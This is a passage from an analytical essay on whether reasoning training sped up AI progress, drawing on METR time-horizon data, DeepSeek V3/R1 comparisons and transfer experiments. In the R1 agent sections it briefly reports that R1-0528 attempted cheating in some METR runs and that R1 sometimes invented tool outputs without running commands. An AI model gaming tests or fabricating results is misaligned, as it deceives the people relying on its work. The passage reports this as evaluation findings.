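The horizon trend shifted when METR changed its tasks in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. It also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The table gives the horizon's doubling time before and after these changes.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
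|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures for 2019 onwards agree partly because METR kept its original estimates for the oldest models. For models since 2023, the new figure implies noticeably faster progress, although the models hadn't changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

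Between GPT-4o and o3, released eleven months apart, the horizon rose about tenfold on the original tasks and software, from 9.2 to 94 minutes. On the revised tasks and new software, it rose more than twentyfold, from about 5 minutes to 119. Some of the difference comes from the software. When METR ran the original tasks in Inspect, the new software, GPT-4o's horizon dropped from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and both GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse.

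In both columns, the doubling time still gets shorter as the starting date gets later. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt calculated slower rates but also found a speed-up, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In his figures, more of the change came after reasoning models arrived. All of these calculations show a speed-up, but its exact date depends on which tasks, models and months an analyst includes.

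Uncertainty in the human times has less effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts lengthens AI horizons by 28% to 47%, but the reanalysis changed doubling times by less than 10%. The trend's slope could be biased if harder tasks went to more skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are and newer models' horizons would be underestimated. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

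### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Much of the growth in task horizons in 2024 was between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. If that made the range easy to cross, AI ability may not have improved any faster in 2024 than before.

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data set the relationship instead. The simpler of their two models is

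$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where p is the chance that AI j completes a task of human length t, αⱼ is that AI's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. The function f can never fall, but it can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side equals zero.

Suppose that β is 1 and that each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only a tenth of a unit. An AI would then need only about 0.4 units of extra ability to lengthen its horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is almost four doublings, but a whole unit to double it from 30 minutes to an hour.

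Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did, mainly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. In their second, more detailed model, some of these AIs' new horizon estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. GPT-4o is in this group, so a statement such as "the horizon tripled after GPT-4o" is unreliable if it refers to the horizon in minutes.

As a statement about ability, though, it holds up surprisingly well. The second model also gives each AI an ability score based on its results across all the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores and found that they matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than the pair's own corrected horizons did. METR's straight line cuts through the flat stretch, so in practice its "minutes" work as a scale of ability. On that scale, the gain from GPT-4o's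 9.2 minutes to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29.0 is about as large as a later gain from one hour to a little over three.

Nearly all of the 2024 jump therefore remains when measured by the models' ability, but much less of it is certain when measured by the length of task they could complete. A close match over the whole range could still hide errors for a few models, which would matter when comparing o1-preview with a Claude model whose horizon is only a few minutes different. But the flat stretch doesn't remove the timing objection, because the ordinary models' gains in ability remain too. It also doesn't affect growth since o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes was already beyond the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

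### The missing record for deduction

Of the claim's two measures, only time horizons have a dated record good enough to look for a change of pace. None of the deduction tests discussed so far provides one. ProLong's eight models are all reasoning models, so its results include no earlier non-reasoning models for comparison. LogicTree includes both reasoning and non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, but its scores are too few and too inconsistent to form a trend.

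Mathematics is the closest substitute for a measure of deduction depth in Epoch AI's study, and progress in mathematics sped up. But mathematics exams also test knowledge and technique, and developers trained reasoning models directly on mathematics. Scores could rise because models had learned more methods or made fewer algebra mistakes, even if they couldn't follow longer deductions.

This gap weakens the argument because the prediction that both measures speed up together has been properly tested on only one of them, and because the order of events is unknown. If deduction depth improved first and horizons followed a few months later, that would suggest that better deduction helped agents complete longer tasks. If horizons improved first, as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results might indicate, the two gains probably had partly separate causes.

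Researchers could still build such a record by giving models from each year since 2023 the same test, with text of constant length. They would have to rely largely on open models, whose weights remain available, because OpenAI has withdrawn some of the most useful closed ones. METR had to finish measuring o1-preview and an early GPT-4 before they became unavailable.

A related measure, the time horizon of models that must answer without writing a chain of thought, does go back to 2019. It covers many kinds of task, some of which require several dependent steps. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra roughly in line with the UK AI Security Institute's separate estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics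 alone. The model did much better than earlier ones on serial reasoning, including problems in which each look-up depends on the result of the previous one.

The models weren't allowed to write a chain of thought for these answers, so the ability to combine steps inside the network has also improved quickly. Reinforcement learning may have contributed by changing the network's weights, but so may better pretraining. In either case, some of the progress in serial reasoning doesn't come from models writing more.

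### The trend in 2026

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. The outlet gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's earlier plot, compared with the seven months METR first reported for 2019 to 2025. The update also changed the tasks, so its results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

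Other evidence suggests a second speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic already had reasoning models during the slower period, so their introduction can't explain this second change. Progress can evidently speed up for other reasons, which is grounds for more caution about attributing the 2024 change to whatever was newest at the time.

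### Checkable work and judgment

Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs a result that a program can check. If this training caused the speed-up, progress should be fastest on tasks with checkable results and slower on tasks that call for judgment. The recent evidence roughly fits this pattern.

METR's November update includes some judgment tasks from AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to decisions whose success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as which research direction to pursue.

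Models also fall short on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the index.

These results measure how good models are now, but the claim is about how fast they improved. Models may have been much worse at designing tests or rating arguments in 2023 and have improved just as quickly since. They may also be weak at judgment for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning, such as a lack of written examples of how experts make these decisions. To show that progress on judgment did not speed up, researchers would need scores on the same judgment tasks from before and after September 2024.

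In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) converts models' index scores into expected time horizons on METR's tasks and compares them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than METR's extrapolated trend.

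A slower rate on messier work matches the reinforcement-learning explanation's prediction. But Naam's expected horizons are extrapolations, not measurements, and four months is a short time to judge a trend. Internal work may also differ from METR's tasks in more than how easy it is to check. For example, it can require knowledge of a company's code and earlier decisions, which an agent has to learn as it works.

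There is also a selection problem, because METR's earlier tasks were all scored automatically, as were most of the benchmarks with records long enough for Epoch AI's analysis. Any speed-up found with these tests is therefore in checkable work, whatever caused it. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

Even a proven gap in growth could have causes other than reinforcement learning. Developers have deliberately worked on programming and mathematics, where they could use better pretraining data or better tools as well as training on rewards. Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up even though a program can check its answers, which is weak evidence that being checkable isn't enough. Progress may have sped up wherever developers concentrated their effort, with reinforcement learning as one of several methods they used. The pattern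 also doesn't distinguish between the two versions of the claim, because a mathematics problem and a long software task can both end in an automatic check.

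## The same base model before and after reasoning training

Trend lines can't separate the effect of reasoning training from everything else that changed in late 2024. Two models built on the same base model make a better test because they share their pretraining. DeepSeek released an ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on the same base, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. If reasoning training helps models complete both longer deductions and longer agent tasks, R1 should do better than V3 on both. R1 did far better on most reasoning tests, but only slightly better as an agent.

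### How well the two models match

V3 and R1 both began as DeepSeek-V3 Base, so differences in size or pretraining data can't explain a gap between them. R1's reasoning training consisted mostly of self-contained problems in mathematics, programming and logic, so comparing the two models tests the narrow version of the claim.

According to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025), the company produced R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples. Some of R1's gains over its base model may therefore come from imitation. R1-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, would be a cleaner comparison, but METR ran its agent tests on R1 instead.

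DeepSeek also partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1 built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5, as Epoch AI points out. V3 had therefore already learned some reasoning from a model trained to reason, so the gap between V3 and R1 probably understates how much reasoning training would improve a model that had never had any.

### What R1 gained on reasoning tests

The widest gap is in the running-sum task, where V3 failed at four steps in one turn and R1 passed 100, a difference of at least 25-fold. But V3 had to answer without a chain of thought, so this comparison is between trained reasoning and no written reasoning. Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary models completed significantly more steps when a prompt asked them to reason first. Prompting V3 in this way would therefore have closed some of the gap without further training.

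Tests on which ordinary models normally write out their working give a fairer comparison, and R1 still leads on most of them. On the deduction test LogicTree, R1 averaged 44% and V3 averaged 9%. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) grades the difficulty of computer-generated arithmetic problems by the number of operations they need. A model's score is the area under its accuracy curve, from two operations up to the point where its accuracy falls below 5%, so models that stay accurate on longer problems score higher. R1 scored 8,535 and V3 scored 3,606. On each of the three sets of problems, R1 scored between 1.7 and 3.6 times as high as V3. The number of operations isn't quite the same as deduction depth, because some operations don't depend on one another, but a model that loses track after a few dependent steps can't do well on either.

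In *FATE* (2025), a test of difficult algebra, R1 solved 71% of the problems in one set when it wrote its solutions in ordinary language, compared with 40% for V3. Yet the DeepSeek models often started with similar ideas and sometimes made the same mistakes. This is roughly what one would expect if the shared base model supplied the knowledge and intuition, and the later training made R1 better at carrying an approach through.

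R1 doesn't always outperform V3. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025) uses problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, at ten levels of difficulty. On one type of problem, R1 led V3 by 83% to 74% at level five, but both scored 34% at level eight. On another type, V3 led by 56% to 39% at level five. In *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025), V3 beat R1 by 87.4 to 72.2 on one measure and by 82 to 45 on another. R1's long chains of thought may give it more chances to make mistakes, or may run into output limits, but we can't determine the reason from the scores alone.

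R1 also has limits on longer or larger problems. It solved 78.7% of the grid puzzles in *ZebraLogic* (2025), more than twice Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36.2%, but fell behind o1 on the larger ones. In *CogniLoad* (2025), which varies the length of logic puzzles, the updated R1-0528 solved 97% at length 20 and 27% at length 250.

R1's extra tokens don't fully account for its lead over ordinary models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of Guo and colleagues' paper, reports that a majority vote among 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved the model's results on competition mathematics, although the 16 answers together used more tokens than R1 did.

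### What R1 gained as an agent

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* put V3's time horizon at about 30 minutes. Its later *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, from March 2025, used a slightly different set of tasks and gave just under 33 minutes for V3 and just over 35 for R1. METR was surprised that so much extra thinking had made so little difference. R1 was also only marginally better on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems.

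METR tested both models again in June 2025, along with an updated version of each. It ran every model eight times on 131 tasks, added results from a set of very short tasks, and used nearly the same scaffold throughout.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, minutes (interval) | 80% horizon, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 18.5 (8.8–34.7) | 3.9 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 26.9 (13.7–50.6) | 4.3 |
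| V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23.1 (11.0–41.8) | 5.3 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31.2 (13.0–63.9) | 3.8 |

Since horizons grow exponentially, doublings are a natural unit for the gain. From V3 to R1, it is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{26.9}{18.5}\right) \approx 0.54$$

or just over half a doubling. The gain from V3-0324 to R1-0528 is 0.43 doublings. At the pace METR had measured for models since 2024, on its original tasks, half a doubling is about two months of progress. In the March figures the gain was less than a tenth of a doubling.

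The intervals overlap heavily, so neither gain is certain. But as with METR's earlier horizons, the order of the models is more reliable than the intervals suggest. R1 came out ahead in March and June, and R1-0528 beat V3-0324, so a small positive effect is more likely than none.

At 80% success, even that small effect is in doubt. The gain from V3 to R1 shrinks to 0.17 doublings, and R1-0528's horizon is half a doubling shorter than V3-0324's. For the updated models, the two horizons imply that success falls less steeply for R1-0528 as tasks get longer. In METR's success formula, the steepness β is

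$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(h_{50}/h_{80})}$$

where h₅₀ and h₈₀ are the horizons at 50% and 80% success. This gives 0.94 for V3-0324 and 0.65 for R1-0528. The two curves cross at about 12 minutes. On a two-hour task, the formula gives R1-0528 a 29% chance of success and V3-0324 a 17% chance, but on tasks under 12 minutes, V3-0324 is slightly more reliable.

The crossing point is very uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. Longer tasks leave more room for reasoning to help, while a model that occasionally mishandles a tool will fail some tasks however easy they are. Cheating is unlikely to explain the pattern. METR scored any run with attempted cheating as zero, but R1-0528 tried to cheat in only 15 of 1,048 runs, and none of those attempts would have earned full marks.

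### Whether the agent test was fair

METR's scaffold gave V3 some of the benefits of a reasoning model by prompting it to write a plan and rate several possible commands before each action, as the scaffold for o1 did. V3 performed much worse with a simpler scaffold. The agent test therefore compares prompted reasoning with trained reasoning, whereas the running-sum result compares trained reasoning with no reasoning. This difference could explain a good part of the contrast between the two results.

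It can't explain all of R1's lead, because R1 is also far ahead on tests like LogicTree and GSM-Infinite, where V3 could normally write out its steps. METR noticed a similar contrast within programming. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 30 percentage points higher than V3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, but only 7 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing reported bugs in real software projects. The lead was 38 points on Codeforces programming-contest problems but 3 points on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code. R1 gained most on problems like those it was trained on. Ease of grading alone doesn't explain the difference, because a program checks the results in both LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified.

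METR also gave R1 a larger token budget, up to eight million tokens per run compared with two million for V3. This favoured R1, but its lead was still small. METR expected that a higher budget would not have helped V3 much, so the difference probably had little effect on the results.

R1 had handicaps of its own, mostly in handling tools. It had no built-in tool calling at the time, so METR had it write each command inside a marked block of code. METR found that R1 sometimes wrote no command, or several at once. Sometimes it wrote out a tool call in its chain of thought and made up the result without running anything. It also recovered poorly from mistakes and could fail to debug its own program over several attempts. These errors have little to do with the depth of a deduction. For example, an agent that invents the output of a test will draw wrong conclusions however well it reasons from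 that output.

V3 characteristically failed by trying the same action over and over. METR, which observed this, thought V3 behaved more like a chatbot than an agent. METR's list of R1's common failures doesn't include such looping. This fits the idea that trained reasoning helps a model avoid continuing a pattern of mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues also found to be a weakness of V3. But breaking out of a loop is of limited use if the next attempted fix also fails.

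METR had also spent less than a week adapting its scaffold to R1 before the March test, and only about one working day on each model before the June test. Even this brief work noticeably improved R1's results on practice tasks, and METR suspected that basic training for agent work could help both models significantly. A better scaffold might therefore have widened the gap, although it might also have helped V3.

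The horizon rose more between OpenAI's models, by 1.27 doublings from GPT-4o to o1-preview, and METR noted the contrast with DeepSeek. However, GPT-4o was tested with the simpler kind of scaffold that had failed to bring out V3's abilities. METR says this scaffold worked well for most leading models, so the choice of scaffold may account for only part of the difference. OpenAI has also not published enough about o1-preview to show that it differs from GPT-4o only in reasoning training.

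In the DeepSeek results, something other than weak reasoning may have kept V3 from completing longer tasks, or reasoning training may have given R1 an ability it couldn't use until it had also learned to handle tools. A developer could test this by giving V3 and R1 the same agent-specific training. If R1's lead then grew, reasoning training would have produced an ability that the first tests missed. If both models improved equally, the two kinds of training would be contributing separately. Either result would be a problem for the narrow version.

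### Models trained only on mathematics

Smaller experiments control the training more tightly. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter open model, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. They trained two others to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, one using solutions written after long thinking and the other using solutions written with thinking mode off. The planning test, ACPBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about actions and plans in 13 classic planning settings.

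| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Planning questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 29.7% | 10.7% | 69.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 40.6% | 65.4% | 70.0% |
| Imitation with long thinking | 52.0% | 21.9% | 68.6% | 42.3% |
| Imitation without thinking mode | 16.0% | 23.5% | 69.3% | 41.4% |

The planning score rose sixfold with no planning problems in training, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that mathematical reasoning carries over to agents. The model that imitated solutions without thinking scored slightly higher still, although it had hardly improved on the AIME, so a longer or better chain of thought can't be the main reason for its gain.

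A more likely reason is that the base model often failed to give a usable answer. If each question has four options, random guessing would score 25%, well above the base model's 10.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, another base model in the study, scored 0.3%, which is hard to explain by bad planning alone. Almost any further training could teach a model to finish its answer in the required form.

This also inflates the study's measure of transfer. Huan and colleagues calculate a Transferability Index:

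$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain outside mathematics}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

The relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so a very low starting score makes it very large. For planning questions it is (65.4 − 10.7)/10.7, or about 5.1, compared with about 0.37 for LiveCodeBench. Huan and colleagues report an index of about 80 for transfer to other kinds of reasoning, but planning questions account for nearly nine-tenths of the total gain outside mathematics.

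Another pair of models in the study gives better evidence of real transfer. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, scored 86.1% on the planning questions, compared with 42.1% for its base model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was trained from the same base model to follow instructions, scored 72.1%. It can presumably handle the multiple-choice format, so DAPO-Qwen-32B's 14-point lead over it probably reflects better reasoning about plans.

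Agents also need to follow instructions. After reinforcement learning, the model in the table did this about as well as before, while both models trained by imitation got much worse. R1's training included some imitation, which may therefore have contributed to its trouble with instructions in METR's tests. But Huan and colleagues' training examples were all mathematical, and R1's may not have been.

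None of these planning questions requires a model to act and then deal with the result. Working out which action is possible in a given situation is therefore more like solving a logic problem than debugging for an hour.

In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a test in which the models did act. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, using 100 updates, each with 64 problems and eight answers per problem. They then tested it in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and WebShop, the simulated online shop. Two other copies also practised three puzzle games, Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. One was trained with GRPO using rewards for the game's final result, while the other received rewards from a solver for good individual moves.

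| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop partial credit | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 11.6% | 21.8% | 0.5% |
| Mathematics, and games with rewards for results | 11.0% | 32.8% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics, and games with rewards for moves | 16.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% |

This result supports the narrow version more directly than the other experiments do. Training on mathematics alone raised the success rate on tasks in an unfamiliar household from about one in 75 to one in nine. In the shopping tasks, the model came closer to meeting the customer's request but almost never met it fully.

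The base model's poor formatting may explain some of this improvement too. It scored 7% on GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, where guessing would score about 25%. Mathematics training raised its score to 35%. A model that has learned to produce clear answers will probably also produce more valid actions. A comparison with a copy trained to follow instructions without reinforcement learning would help separate better reasoning from better formatting. Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained a single small model in each way, and the household and shop tasks are far simpler than METR's longer ones.

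The game results only partly support the broad version of the claim. Training the model on the games with outcome-based rewards raised its partial credit in WebShop by 11 points but did not change its success rate in ALFWorld. The model made larger gains when it received feedback on each move, which outcome-based reinforcement learning does not provide.

Transfer in the other direction looks weaker. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests a model before and after reinforcement learning on questions that require searching for information. After training, the model could answer five comparison questions that it couldn't answer before, and it lost one. The training did not include mathematics, and the model could solve 84 mathematics problems both before and after, with three gained and three lost. This resembles one of the results that would count against the broad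 version, since agent training improved agent work and left reasoning unchanged. But a problem counted as solvable if the model got it right at least once in 64 attempts, so the model could have become more reliable at mathematics without solving more problems by this measure. The test also doesn't measure deduction depth directly.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by the Alice AI Team at the Russian technology company Yandex, reports that training a much larger model on examples of reasoning was also not enough to make it perform well as an agent. Adding examples of tool use late in pretraining improved the results of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At that stage, the team was training the model to predict written examples, not rewarding it for correct answers, so the finding is only indirect evidence about the narrow version. It does suggest that the gap between reasoning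 and acting in R1 was not unique to DeepSeek.

### How much pretraining the training replaces

Epoch AI has estimated how much more pretraining an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. Epoch AI first fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models, so that it could predict a benchmark score from the amount of training compute. It then found the point on the curve that matched the score of a reasoning model such as o1. The compute-equivalent gain is

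$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

where C_ordinary is the compute used to train the ordinary model, here GPT-4o, and C_equivalent is the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of those science questions, the result was about 9. GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times its training compute to do as well. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models in its comparison probably took less than 20% more compute to train than their ordinary counterparts.

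Across GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests, the central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI considers this strong evidence of a very large improvement, at least on some benchmarks, but warns that the figures are highly uncertain because it had few data points, some test questions may have leaked into the training data, and it had to guess which models formed a pair. It also ignored improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the estimate too low. There were too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve, so there is no equivalent figure for V3 and R1.

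The estimate also applies only to question-and-answer tests. Across a wider set of Epoch AI's benchmarks, reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10%, including a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, and improved by more than five percentage points on most of the rest. Most benchmarks also have easily checked answers, which favours reasoning models. A tenfold gain on science and mathematics questions is compatible with a gain of half a doubling in METR's tests.

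Longer thinking accounts for part of the tenfold figure. Epoch AI tried to separate its effect from that of training by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and turning it on roughly doubled the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain were tenfold, training and extended thinking would each contribute a factor of about three. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The split also depends on how long the model thinks, since extended thinking made its output 10 to 20 times longer and larger token budgets tended to produce larger gains.

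## The same model with more or less thinking

Reasoning training can improve a model in two ways. It changes the weights, which may make the model better even if it writes no more than before. It also teaches the model to write many more tokens, which adds computation every time someone uses it. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attributed about half of the improvement to each effect. Toby Ord used the same data to argue that most of it came from the extra tokens.

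### Ord's calculation

Epoch AI had credited training with everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained while extended thinking was off. But even then, the model wrote a chain of thought about twice as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so some of that gain came from extra tokens. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), corrects for this. He plots Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the tokens it wrote, and they lie close to a straight line. The line gives the score the model would get if it wrote only as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between the two models at that length is the gain from training, and the rest of the climb is the gain from writing more:

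$$R(n_1) - B(n_0) = \big[R(n_0) - B(n_0)\big] + \big[R(n_1) - R(n_0)\big]$$

Here B is the older model's score and R is the reasoning model's. The older model writes n₀ tokens, and the reasoning model writes n₁ tokens when it thinks longest.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from writing more | Share from writing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
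| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the 28-point gain required chains of thought up to 30 times as long, or about 19 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Ord assumes that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic also improved the base model, training's share of the gain is even smaller. A straight line can't fit scores near 0% or 100%, but Ord reports that training's share is still by far the smaller when he uses curves that flatten at the ends.

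This explains the costs but only partly explains the causes, because Ord has no data on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 30 times as many tokens. An ordinary model may gain little from the extra tokens, since majority voting barely helped GPT-4o in competition mathematics. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained just as little, all 34 points depended on the training. Ord says the training teaches a model to use longer chains productively. The 28 points therefore needed both the training and the tokens, which fits the claim that reinforcement learning caused the gains.

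Ord's second argument concerns how long such gains can continue. Using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning typically brings the same improvement as 100 times as much computation when the model is used. If scores rise with the logarithm of each, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises them half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking. Developers could afford the first few increases because they started from very little reinforcement learning. On this account, more reinforcement learning does give larger gains, as the claim predicts, but each further gain soon becomes very expensive.

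### Longer thinking or longer tasks

Ord's three tests use questions that a model answers in one response. He raises a related problem for agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* METR's graphs show agents completing longer and longer tasks, but not how much the work costs. If agents complete longer tasks only by using far more tokens, longer thinking could explain most of the growth in time horizons.

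Ryan Greenblatt disagrees. His reply, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, starts from the fact that longer tasks also take people longer. He therefore divides the cost of the AI's work by the cost of paying a person to do the same task:

$$r = \frac{\text{cost of the AI's work}}{\text{cost of a person's work}}$$

Suppose a person earns $60 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $3, so r is 5%. A newer agent spends four times as much, $12, on a four-hour task. The person would have cost $240, so r is still 5%, and Greenblatt would say the newer agent is simply doing a bigger job. If it had spent $120, r would have risen to 50%, and he would count the gain as coming from extra computation.

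He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with models completing longer tasks at about the same fraction of human cost. He allows for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which kind of progress occurred. A commenter on the post suggests testing this by checking whether the cost of agents' work doubles faster than their time horizons do.

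*More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has since found that longer tasks do need more tokens. It covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, and measures the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each one. That minimum grew as a power of the time a person needs for the task, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. This is close to the proportional relationship that Greenblatt assumes. But these minimums can't show whether agents typically used more tokens on a given task as they improved.

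Ord's and Greenblatt's arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Ord measured the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, whereas Greenblatt's suspicion is about the following year. People still take as long to solve a mathematics problem as they did before reasoning models, so a model that writes 30 times as much about it raises r about thirtyfold at a constant price per token. By Greenblatt's definition, Ord's gains on mathematics therefore come from extra computation. Thinking may have increased sharply once, and agents may then have taken on longer tasks without thinking much more per hour of human work. If so, something other than longer thinking must explain the later growth in horizons, possibly further reinforcement learning or better pretraining.

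### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Another way to separate the effect of a model's weights from the effect of its reasoning tokens is to have it answer without writing any reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) reports a study that tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on questions from 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use and topics relevant to AI safety. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing out reasoning before they answered.

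The researchers then fitted METR's S-shaped curve to success rates and human solution times. The times came from measurements for some benchmarks, small trials for others, and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. As a check that didn't rely on human times, they also measured each question by the fewest tokens the reasoning model o3-mini used to solve it across eight attempts. On that scale, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

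| Measure | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human time, no chain of thought | 373 days | 167–691 days |
| o3-mini's tokens, no chain of thought | 437 days | 341–571 days |

Ward and colleagues compare the 373-day doubling time without written reasoning to a doubling time of 182 days on METR's tasks, where models can reason in writing. They attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they believe has produced most of the gains since GPT-4. If both figures were exact and the tasks were the same, horizons would double about twice a year with written reasoning and once a year without it.

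Neither condition holds. The interval for the slower trend, 167 to 691 days, includes 182, so the two rates may not differ. The interval for the token measure doesn't include 182, but a doubling in o3-mini's tokens doesn't necessarily mean a doubling in human time. The tasks are also very different from METR's mostly technical ones, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. When Ward and colleagues split their questions by subject, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days.

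Even a clear difference wouldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The growth without a chain of thought includes gains from better pretraining, and reinforcement learning may also have changed how much a model can work out before it writes anything. Reasoning models may also do unusually badly when they have to answer immediately, because they have had little training in it. The study shows that models improved a good deal without writing more, and later results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that this is still happening.

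### Raising the effort on agent tasks

Many reasoning models now have an effort setting that changes how much the model thinks without changing its weights. If a researcher keeps the tasks and the scaffold fixed, any difference in performance between settings comes from how the model uses its computation.

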